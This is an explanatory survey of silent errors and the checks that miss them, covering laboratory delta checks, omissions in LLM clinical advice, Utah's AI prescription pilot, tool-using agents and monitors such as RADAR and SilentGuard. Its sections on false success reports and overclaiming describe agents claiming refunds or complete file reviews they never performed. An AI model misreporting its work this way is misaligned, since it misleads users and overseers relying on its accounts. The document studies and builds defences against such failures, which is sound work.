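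Automatic checks can pass most laboratory results. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that one laboratory released 71.1% of its tests automatically, and *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports that another released 75.2% of 57,488 thyroid specimens. In a trial at the second laboratory, two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of the 4,540 specimens that had passed and found no errors. That is reassuring, but it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or some 90 of the 4,540 specimens. The technologists could also have missed a normal-looking result from another patient's blood.

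A wrong result can look like an ordinary symptom. If fluid from a drip gets into a blood sample, it dilutes the hemoglobin, and the patient appears to need a transfusion. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* used machine learning to estimate how often this happens at two institutions. It found likely contamination in about 2% of sets of three blood counts from inpatients. Contaminated counts preceded 2,376 possibly unnecessary transfusions in 2024, or 6% to 9% of the inpatient transfusions for which a set of counts was available. These errors are estimated and unconfirmed, because the researchers identified the contamination and judged the need for transfusion after the fact.

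### Delta checks and mislabeled samples

Mislabeled samples are even harder to catch with limits, because the measurement is correct. Laboratories put a check digit in each ID number to catch typing mistakes, but CAP Today's *Catching ID errors* points out that a tube with the wrong label carries another patient's valid number and check digit.

The *delta check* compares a result with the same patient's previous one:

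change = (current result − previous result) / previous result × 100%

If the change is outside set limits, the laboratory investigates. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, used a year of results from a Barcelona hospital to set limits for each test so that 90% of changes fell between them. The limits for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, were −25% and +40%. A rise from 70 to 105 micromoles per liter is a 50% increase, so it would trigger the check, although both values are normal for many men.

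The limits were tested on 43 reports with real errors. Fluid from a drip had contaminated 31 of the samples, and the other 12 were mislabeled. The creatinine limits caught 10 of the 12 mislabeled samples, the potassium limits 6 and the glucose limits 3. Together, the limits for all the tests caught all 43 errors.

Laboratory staff had already found the errors in these 43 reports by looking for implausible results, so the perfect score does not show whether the limits would catch errors that looked plausible to staff. The limits for each test also flag 10% of ordinary changes by design. If five tests were independent, 41% of reports would have at least one flag (1 − 0.9⁵). Related tests tend to change together, so the real figure would be lower, but staff would still have many flags to investigate. Only 46% to 63% of results, depending on the test, had an earlier result to compare with.

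To find the errors that laboratories miss, Raymond, Dell'Osso and colleagues (2024), in *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?*, blood-typed samples labeled with the same patient's name and found 3.17 mismatches per 1,000. The laboratory's usual methods had detected 1.15 mislabeled samples per 1,000, according to Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, who add the two rates to get 4.32. On those figures, the laboratory caught about 27% of mislabeled samples. That share is rough because the 2024 study was a pilot, and it may be even lower because blood typing can't detect a swap between two people with the same blood type.

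AHRQ PSNet's *Right patient wrong sample* gives a much higher figure: laboratories detect 85% of mislabeled specimens before they release a result. The two figures probably describe different sets of errors. Technicians find most of the errors in the 85% when a specimen arrives and its label doesn't match the request form. This comparison can't reveal the error if the label and the form both name the same wrong patient. A count based on laboratory records would also leave out errors that nobody discovered.

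A laboratory can't simply tighten its delta limits, because sick patients' results do change. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) examined 4,505 testing episodes with delta alerts at 49 laboratories. Only 12 involved mislabeled samples, or about one in 375. Another 222 involved other testing problems, such as contamination and clotting. Many of the rest reflected changes in the patient's condition or treatment, and laboratories most often reported the result unchanged.

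Combining several measurements works better than relying on one. Sürmeli and colleagues trained a model on the differences between two blood counts and simulated mislabeling by swapping samples between patients on the same ward. The most useful single measurement was the average size of the red blood cells, which is fairly stable in one person but differs between people. Using it alone caught about 75% of the swaps, and using all nine measurements caught about 93%.

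In that experiment, about half of the pairs were swaps. Sürmeli and colleagues also estimated the results at a more realistic rate of 0.5%. With a threshold that caught 80% of swaps, the model would catch 40 of the 50 swaps in 10,000 samples and raise about 190 false alarms, so about 17% of its alarms would be correct. The swaps it missed probably involved patients with similar blood. The experiment also left out patients with only one sample or a recent transfusion, who are harder to check.

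### Advice that leaves something out

Clinical advice from a language model may contain several orders, along with tests, referrals and instructions for the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm such advice could cause. The researchers took 100 cases across ten specialties in which primary care doctors had asked Stanford specialists for advice, and changed minor details to protect the patients' privacy.

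For these cases, the researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions, including harmful ones. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). A language model then matched each system's advice to the rated actions. The model agreed with physicians on the matches about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

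In the first version of the study, the best of 31 models made 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases, and the worst made about 40. Of the severe errors, 76.6% were omissions. Wu and colleagues later tested newer models and four clinical search tools. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

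The share of severe errors due to omissions partly reflects how the benchmark works. In the first version, omissions made up 63.9% of the severe errors even for a program that chose actions at random. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. Omissions were still clearly more common than chance would explain, and the best models did better mainly because they missed fewer tests and follow-up steps. The harm rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not what happened to real patients.

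A validator that tests each written order can't detect these omissions. If every order in a plan passes, the plan still passes after one is deleted. Even an empty plan passes, because it has no orders that could break a limit. Wu and colleagues included an empty plan as a comparison, and it had potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the later one, more than any model they tested.

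If more than 80% of severe errors are omissions, even a perfect check on the written recommendations would catch less than 20% of them. A medication knowledge base would catch fewer, because some harmful recommendations concern tests or procedures. Others involve drugs at normal doses. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. The weaker of two example answers proposed giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction, and a dose limit could accept every drug in that plan. The stronger answer canceled the infusion, because the guidance is to stop nivolumab after a reaction that serious.

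A hospital could add rules that require one action when a plan includes another, such as a kidney test with certain drugs, but these rules catch only the omissions that someone foresaw. Catching the others would require working out from the patient's case what a good plan should contain, which is most of the work of giving advice.

Clinical notes and discharge summaries have the same problem. If a model invents a statement, a checker can look for evidence of it in the chart or in a recording of the visit. If the model omits an allergy, there is no statement to look up, so the checker has to start from the chart and decide which facts the summary needs. Readers also have difficulty noticing omissions because, as Wu and colleagues write, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

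Better models do not necessarily make this problem worse by leaving mainly the errors a check can't catch. In the later version of the study, omissions made up a smaller share of severe errors for stronger models than for weaker ones, so a check on written recommendations could in principle catch a larger share of the stronger models' severe errors.

### Comparison with doctors

Doctors also leave out important actions. In the first version of the study, ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using reference works and the internet but no AI. On a safety score that gave more weight to severe errors, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The average model was 15.6 points more likely than the physicians to include every important action.

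The comparison included only ten physicians, and it was somewhat unfair to them because they were generalists answering questions that other generalists had sent to specialists. But many patients wait a long time for a specialist, so a generalist's judgment is often the real alternative.

Wu and colleagues later ran a randomized study with 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 significantly improved their plans, although many physicians made little use of it. The model often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's advice alone.

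These results are a good argument for using strong models in this kind of consultation. They also suggest a gap in hospitals' existing checks, since the software doesn't flag a forgotten test whether a doctor or a model writes the order. The study covered written questions about outpatients, so it doesn't establish how models compare with doctors in emergencies or on hospital wards. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 questions from patients.

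### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions without requiring a doctor to approve each one. State and federal law don't allow this, but Utah waived its rules and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

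The pilot has fairly strict limits. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic left out narcotics, stimulants, injectable drugs and antibiotics for short-term illness (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). The system can only renew drugs a patient already takes, for 30 to 90 days (The AI Institute for Gastroenterology, *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox*). It also verifies the patient's identity, screens for reasons not to take the drug, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

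Judging by these descriptions, the limits would work roughly as follows:

| Limit | What it would stop | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of drugs | An opioid or a stimulant | A listed drug that the patient should no longer take |
| Renewals only | A new drug for a mistaken diagnosis | A drug that a doctor prescribed by mistake |
| 30 to 90 days' supply | A year without another check | Harm within those days |
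| Screening for reasons not to take the drug | A conflict with a condition the system has been told about | A conflict with a condition the patient forgot to mention |
| Passing on uncertain cases | A case the system recognizes as doubtful | A mistake that raises no doubt |

Together, these limits rule out many of the most dangerous possibilities, but they are much less effective when the patient's condition changes. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, so the usual dose of a diabetes drug is no longer safe. The drug is on the list, the dose matches the old prescription and the patient feels fine. A recent kidney test would reveal the problem only if the system received the result.

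The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. It weighed the benefits of access against the information US clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is reasonable because a doctor who renews a drug without looking at recent test results can make the same mistake.

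Doctors also review the system's early decisions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes a review of the first 250 patients, while Hooper Lundy describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The second review would be much more informative. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Doctors could also approve the system's mistakes if they saw only the information it had used.

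Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Overall agreement is as misleading here as it was for the dose check, because most renewals are probably routine. A more useful figure would be the share of unsafe renewals that the system refuses or passes to a doctor. By July, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

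## Valid tool calls and wrong results in language model agents

A hospital pharmacist asks an AI agent how many children on ward C3 received a certain painkiller in March. The agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return. It sends the hospital's database a query with the ward, the drug and two dates, gets back 41, and answers "41 children". Almost every step can go wrong without causing an error message.

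| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent interprets the question | It looks up March of last year |
| Tool call | The agent chooses a function and its arguments | It writes ward C2 instead of C3 |
| Schema test | Software checks names, types and required fields | It accepts C2, which is a real ward |
| Execution | The database runs the query | It ignores a filter it does not recognize and counts every ward |
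| Returned data | The agent reads the result | It mistakes 41 orders for 41 children |
| Answer | The agent replies | It gives a number that it never looked up |

The schema test is the only step designed to reject anything, and it checks very little. Features that enforce a schema, such as OpenAI's Structured Outputs and Anthropic's strict tool use, cannot ensure that the agent queries the right ward. The execution step does not reliably catch errors either. In tests reported in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), 10 of 15 public data services ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count as a success.

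Wrong values can also be much more common than wrong formats or types. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that writes test scenarios for agents, including the tool calls. Among the calls with faulty arguments, the main problem was an inaccurate value in 223 cases, the wrong format in 35 and the wrong type in 31.

Enforcing a schema can increase the number of valid but wrong outputs. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), small models produced valid outputs 61.5% of the time when the prompt only asked for the format, and 100% of the time when software enforced it. But the share of outputs that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, while the share that were valid and right went from 12% to 11%. A program receiving the enforced outputs would hit fewer format errors but act on many more wrong answers.

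### One wrong argument

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram measured how much damage a single wrong value does. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In the altered runs, software intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one important argument with another valid one, such as Manchester for London, a different patient's number, or a date 180 days away. The agent then received the result of the altered call. It could not refuse the call, but it could notice that the result was wrong and call the tool again.

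Each altered run had a matching run in which the same model did the same task without the alteration. The rise in the error rate mentioned earlier, from 52.4% to 74.5%, comes from 1,085 such pairs across seven models. The agents got 516 of the tasks right without the alteration but failed 286 of those (55%) with it.

The error rate rose twice as much, by 44.7 percentage points (from 26.3% to 71.0%), in the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and every call passed validation. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered runs, so this figure is a less reliable estimate of the alteration's effect than the one for all pairs.

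The agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 newly failed tasks, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 152 of those 157, it had chosen the right argument before the software changed it. An agent that chose Manchester by mistake might be even less likely to notice the error, because the result would match its request.

Two models appeared unaffected only because they often failed to run any tools, and a wrong argument has no effect if the call never runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95. Gemini-2.0-Flash got about 95% of its tasks wrong with or without the alteration, so it would rank as the most robust of the seven models if only the change in error rate were measured.

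These are older models, and the tools were simulated. The prompt also omitted the arguments each tool expected, which caused many avoidable failures. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, which probably notice more of these errors, but a schema would still accept Manchester whichever model supplied it.

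### Scoring runs against the correct data

To score the runs, Gurram wrote a *structured validator*, a program that compares the record of a run with what a correct run would contain. Most of the simulated tools always return the same data for the same arguments, so the program can calculate the correct result. It applies four tests:

1. The agent ran every tool call that the task requires.
2. Those calls ran with the right arguments.
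3. Any changes to the data, such as a new appointment, are the ones the user asked for.
4. The answer contains every required value, and its values agree with the correct tool results.

A run has to pass all four tests. If the user asks about London and the agent only gets data for Manchester, the run fails the second. If the agent then reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the run also fails the fourth.

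Three people also labeled some of the runs. The majority disagreed with the validator on 18 of the 85 runs that both had scored. The tools' actual output supported the validator in 16 of these cases, and the other two were ambiguous.

A panel of three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs and found an increase in errors of only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The panel compared each answer with a reference text, but the benchmark's references describe the task without giving the answer. A judge given only the reference "Weather analysis for Mumbai", for example, cannot tell whether the temperature in the answer is right. The panel marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both sets of runs, so it registered few changes from right to wrong.

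Under a cruder scoring method, based on whether the answer contained words from the reference, the wrong arguments even appeared to help slightly. This is an example of the detection bound, since right and wrong answers matched those references about equally well.

### A monitor that waits for errors

The validator requires the correct result, so it can only be used to score tests, not to check an agent in use. Gurram also tested a runtime monitor that needs only the agent's own records. It withholds the answer after a second schema or tool error, or if the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in any tool result.

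The error-counting rule did not help detect altered arguments, because a call with altered arguments runs normally and produces no error to count. The rule flagged 3.2% of 374 altered runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the alteration.

The monitor reduced the number of wrong answers, but a system that answers fewer questions will nearly always give fewer wrong answers. A fair comparison is random withholding of the same share of answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random withholding would have reduced it to 37.1%, so about 19 of the 23 percentage points of improvement came from answering fewer questions.

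On three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), the monitor's choices were no better than random. With Qwen2.5-7B, only 30% of the answers the monitor let through were right, compared with 45% without a monitor. One problem was that the rule about unsupported numbers also flagged list numbering and parts of dates.

Those scores come from the crude word-matching method, so they are weak evidence. But when Gurram rescored the GPT-4o-mini runs with the validator, even that model's small advantage disappeared. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong. If the same number of tasks had been picked at random, about 130 of them would have been ones the agent got wrong.

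### Analyses that run and give the wrong answer

Agents that analyze data write programs that load, filter and combine tables, and a program can run without errors while answering a different question from the one asked. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies and revises its own analyses. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks, and in 405 of those (70%) it delivered a wrong result that looked normal.

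In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other. The result was a well-formed table with 25 rows instead of five.

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a layer of software between the agent and its data, to catch such errors. The agent submits each operation in a structured form, such as a query together with a list of the tables it uses. RADAR records what the operations return and checks new operations against those records. It would reject the faulty merge before it ran and prompt the agent either to specify how the rows match or to confirm that it wants every combination.

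RADAR also tests filters. Suppose a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the agent asks for rows where the country is "United States". The query would run and return nothing. RADAR rejects the filter and sends the agent the column's actual values, but only if it has a complete list of them. A preview of the first few rows isn't enough, because "United States" might appear further down. If a filter or merge runs and returns no rows, RADAR adds a diagnosis and lets the agent decide what to do, since an empty result can be correct.

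With the same language model, RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, 29% fewer than DS-STAR. RADAR returned no result on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR, so it did not reduce silent errors by refusing to answer.

Yan and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Removing the validation and the repairs it triggers raised silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing the initial step that gathers evidence from the data files raised them to 409, even though the validation was still running. Testing individual operations is probably not much help when the agent starts with poor information about its data.

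The improvement also depended on the kind of error. Errors in transforming data, such as bad merges, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong source or the wrong rows, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR can detect from the operation itself that a merge has no matching rule. Detecting that the agent analyzed the wrong years would require interpreting which years the user meant, which Yan and colleagues deliberately leave to the language model.

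### A row count that exposed a bad merge

Even a simple limit can catch a serious error in a data analysis. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, a system in which language models write data-processing programs and a separate monitor checks the results against fixed rules. Under one rule, the monitor gives a warning if a step increases the number of rows more than fivefold.

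In one task, an agent had to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no column headings, so the program used the first row of data as headings. It then merged the tables on the wrong columns, which produced 260 times as many rows as it should have. The program raised no error and output a valid table.

The row-count rule caught the problem while the system was still testing the program on a 100-row sample. A second rule fired because the share of missing values in the column used for matching had risen by 45 percentage points. The system rewrote the merge to handle files without headings, and the new version passed on the next attempt.

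Khurana argues that no language model checking its own output would flag such a table, because the table is valid and its column names are plausible. That claim may be too strong for the best current models. Still, the rule takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the judgment of the model that made the mistake.

The rule works because this error changed the row count enormously. Another rule in ADP-MA warns when a step removes at least 30% of the rows. If a merge silently dropped one year of data out of ten, the table would shrink by about 10% and neither rule would fire. A merge that matched every row with the wrong partner might not change the row count at all. Stricter limits would catch more of these errors but would also flag many legitimate steps, since summarizing a table normally removes most of its rows.

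### False reports of success

An agent can also fail at a task and report that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of a refund.

Advani analyzed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct state, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account. The agents failed 1,730 tasks and claimed success in 616 of them, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations.

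False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, for example to see whether a phone was working again. This may explain the difference, but telecom was the only setting of this kind, and it differed from the others in other ways.

A second benchmark tested agents on tasks in shopping, payment and music apps. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they explicitly recorded either success or failure. This figure does not apply to all failures, because it covers older models such as GPT-4o and excludes runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything.

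Advani tried to detect the false reports in the customer service conversations. Language models acting as judges did little better than chance, while a simple classifier trained on word patterns did much better. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were false alarms. That could help decide which conversations a person should read. But the classifier learns the vocabulary of one business, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

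Newer agents also give false reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. They then checked the tool-call records to see which files the agents had opened. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full, and a file counted as opened if the agent read even one distinctive line of it.

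The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. The agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the unopened files in another 27.5%. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the user when they had left files unopened.

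The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about whether the agents meant to mislead anyone. They designed the tasks to require thorough reading, so the rates are probably higher than for everyday work.

All of these reports would pass a schema test, but comparing them with the record of tool calls reveals the false claims without anyone having to judge how good the review is.

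### Eight weeks of one production system

Benchmarks come with correct answers, so researchers can count silent errors soon after they happen, but in daily use somebody has to notice them first. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and alerts. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, but the failures lasted 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed them or found their cause.

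Wu sorted the incidents into five classes:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1 | An old version of a scripting language disabled a monitor's own alarm |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A model left out one line, so every later value ended up in the wrong field |
| Errors hidden or stripped of detail | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
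| Errors turned into plausible content | 4 | A model wrote a news analysis based on error messages |
| Skipped steps and faulty diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Most of these failures could happen in any complex software, but the fabricated news analysis required a language model. A nightly job was supposed to find themes in the owner's notes. A malformed character cut a request short, the server returned an error, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the contents of the notes should have been. The model looked for themes in the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. The most important fix was a tiny change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

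Wu examined whether the automated checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks would have fully prevented none and given a partial warning of two. Wu then added new checks, and the expanded set would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

The record excludes problems that the checks caught in time, so the zero is less surprising than it sounds. In 12 of the 15 cases, the failure involved something that no check had been designed to cover, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped. Wu also found that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

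A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of the silent failures by noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or an analysis never arrived. The record covers one system, whose unusually attentive owner classified the incidents with help from the AI model that had helped build the system. The percentages could easily differ elsewhere, and the record omits failures that nobody noticed. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and reports that this still finds more silent failures than the automated checks do.

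## Checks that test relations between outputs, inputs and further queries

Wu's weekly reading finds failures that look odd to a person, and the child's 7 mg order doesn't. The hospital could still catch the error, without knowing the right dose, by asking the model for the same order again with the child's recorded weight changed from 20 kg to 40 kg. The right dose is proportional to weight, so the answer should double. If the model took the weight from another patient's chart, it will probably order 7 mg both times, in which case at least one order must be wrong.

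This is a *relation check*, a test of whether an output agrees with the input, another measurement or the answer to a further query. Laboratory delta checks are another example. Relation checks can get around the detection bound for a single output because they collect more information, but they still miss errors that leave the relation intact. A model that fails to account for the child's drowsiness will order 2 mg and then 4 mg, which passes the check because the dose doubles as it should.

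### Metamorphic testing

Software testers often have to test programs whose right answers nobody knows. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. If it reports a distance of 34, nobody can easily tell whether a shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must also measure 34. The shortest distance from the start to any stop on the route, plus the shortest distance from that stop to the end, must also equal 34. Their program had a bug that could overwrite a shorter distance with a longer one, and these further queries exposed it.

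A *metamorphic relation* is a rule that connects a program's outputs for related inputs. Chen and colleagues proposed using such relations on live systems as well as in testing, as long as the extra queries don't change live data.

A program that gave every distance in miles when the user wanted kilometers would satisfy both relations, so passing the test does not prove an answer right. A program can also fail the test when its original answer is right. In another example, a program solves three equations correctly but, because of a bug, reports no solution when two of the equations are swapped.

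### Mirrored images and disagreeing sensors

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MarMot*, applied metamorphic relations to a moving vehicle. Their monitor mirrors each camera image and runs the driving model on both versions. If the model steers 5° to the right on the original, it should steer 5° to the left on the mirror image. The monitor's score is the size of the discrepancy:

u = |−(steering on the original) − (steering on the mirror image)|

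If right turns are positive, steering angles of 5° and −1° give a score of 4. The monitor combines scores from recent frames, so that a single odd frame does not raise an alarm, and compares the result with a threshold based on normal driving. Other versions darken or blur the image, which should leave the steering almost unchanged.

Each relation requires only one extra run of the driving model. On a small physical vehicle, the monitor detected up to 65% of anomalies with external causes, such as fog, and up to 100% of those caused by badly trained models. In simulation, the figures were 54% and 88%.

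These tests covered lane keeping, which suits mirroring, but on a public road the mirror image would show traffic on the wrong side. The check would also miss a car heading into an empty closed road, because a model that steers straight ahead gives a steering angle of zero for both images.

Designers also have to decide how strict a relation should be. *DeepTest* (2017), which used altered images to test driving models, notes that requiring nearly identical steering on the original and altered images can cause many false alarms, while a looser rule can miss many errors. It therefore allowed about as much variation as the model's usual error on the original images.

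A check can also compare the outputs of models that use different sensors. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote a check that projects each vehicle detected by LiDAR onto the camera image and fires if the camera's model found no vehicle there. They examined 50 randomly chosen alarms and found a real error in 98% of them. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the check misses, such as a truck that both models overlook.

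Kang and colleagues used similar checks on street video to catch errors in which the model's detections of cars flickered on and off. Some of these errors ranked around the 94th percentile of the model's confidence, so a monitor that flagged low confidence would have missed them.

A disagreement between the camera and the LiDAR doesn't show which is wrong. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 labeled objects and found that the more reliable sensor depended on the type of object, not its distance, so a simple rule such as trusting the LiDAR at close range won't settle the disagreement. It is a good reason to slow down, but not to overrule one sensor automatically.

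### Reading back an action

An agent that changes a record can read it back to confirm the change. This would have exposed the airline agent's false report of a refund.

Reading back can also prevent an agent from repeating an action. If an agent sends a customer a welcome message and the connection times out before confirmation arrives, the message may still have gone out, and trying again may send it twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested software that checks whether the action took effect and retries only if it did not. At the highest rate of simulated faults, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 72% to 20% on a task with a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on a task with an invoice. Each figure comes from 25 runs with one small model.

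The check has to cover everything the action was meant to do. An invoice may exist in the database but lack an amount, so a check that only looks for the invoice would miss a half-finished update. Some databases take a moment to show a change, so a check that reads too soon gets the old data and may wrongly trigger a retry. To avoid this, the software can also return "unknown" and wait. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues wrote these checks by hand for each task.

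Reading the database back after an action confirms only that the agent did what it attempted. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the database will show that refund and the check will pass.

### The count identity

The number of records that match a filter and the number that don't must add up to exactly the total. Suppose a catalog has 400 records, of which 90 are tumor samples. A count of tumor samples should return 90, and a count of all other records should return 310. If the service ignores the filter, it returns 400 both times. Either count could be right by itself, but they add up to 800, so at least one must be wrong.

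| How the service behaves | Tumor | Not tumor | Whole catalog | Do the counts add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the filter correctly | 90 | 310 | 400 | Yes |
| Ignores the filter | 400 | 400 | 400 | No |
| Adds one to every count | 91 | 311 | 401 | No |
| Ignores the word "not" | 90 | 90 | 400 | No, though 90 is right |
| Also counts "tumor-adjacent" samples | 115 | 285 | 400 | Yes, though 115 is wrong |

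The check raises a false alarm when a service ignores "not", because only the extra query returns a wrong result. It misses the error when a service includes 25 tumor-adjacent samples, because the service makes the same mistake in both queries.

The test also works for questions with several conditions. For example, the number of tumor samples that passed quality control plus the number that did not must equal the total number of tumor samples.

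The identity holds only if every record either matches the filter or doesn't. If 20 records have no sample type, a correct service may return 90 and 290, which add up to only 380. The counts can also fail to add up if the service estimates its totals or if someone adds records between queries.

### SilentGuard

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi describe SilentGuard, a software layer between an agent and the services it calls. SilentGuard tests each filtered count with the identity. If the test fails, it resends the request. If the test fails again, it removes the count from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. From then on, it accepts only a count from a query that passed the test. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

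The researchers first looked for silent faults in 15 public research services and found at least one in 11 of them. Ten ignored misnamed filters. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error a user could much more easily overlook. Three services ignored a correctly named filter if its value contained a typo.

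Commercial services have similar faults. In *SilentProbe*, a search for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 people when the range was written "51,200", the format the service expected. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, the same number as with no range, so the service had evidently dropped the filter. Agents detected 12% of the silent failures they encountered from unrecognized filter values and repaired none. Several of the researchers work for the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

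To test SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 questions, each asking how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a count, so the agents could not inspect the records. The researchers planted one of six types of fault in the server. The fault recurred on every call, so repeating a question gave the same wrong number.

SilentGuard cut the rate of wrong answers in runs with a fault from 74.0% to 1.7% on seven open models, and from 70.2% to 0.5% on three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. In runs without a fault, the open models answered 84.9% of questions correctly whether or not SilentGuard was used, while the frontier models improved from 92.1% to 98.1% with it. Without SilentGuard, Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of its runs with a fault, more than any open model. Company policy prevents the release of the frontier models' logs from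 this test, so outsiders can't check those counts.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

SilentGuard differs from an ordinary warning in several ways, and Dip and colleagues tested them separately on the seven open models:

| Safeguard | Wrong answers under faults |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Model judge without the extra queries, as advice | 71.7% |
| Model judge without the extra queries, blocking answers | 70.8% |
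| Model judge with the extra queries, as advice | 71.2% |
| Model judge with the extra queries, blocking answers | 6.1% |
| Warning from the count check | 70.1% |
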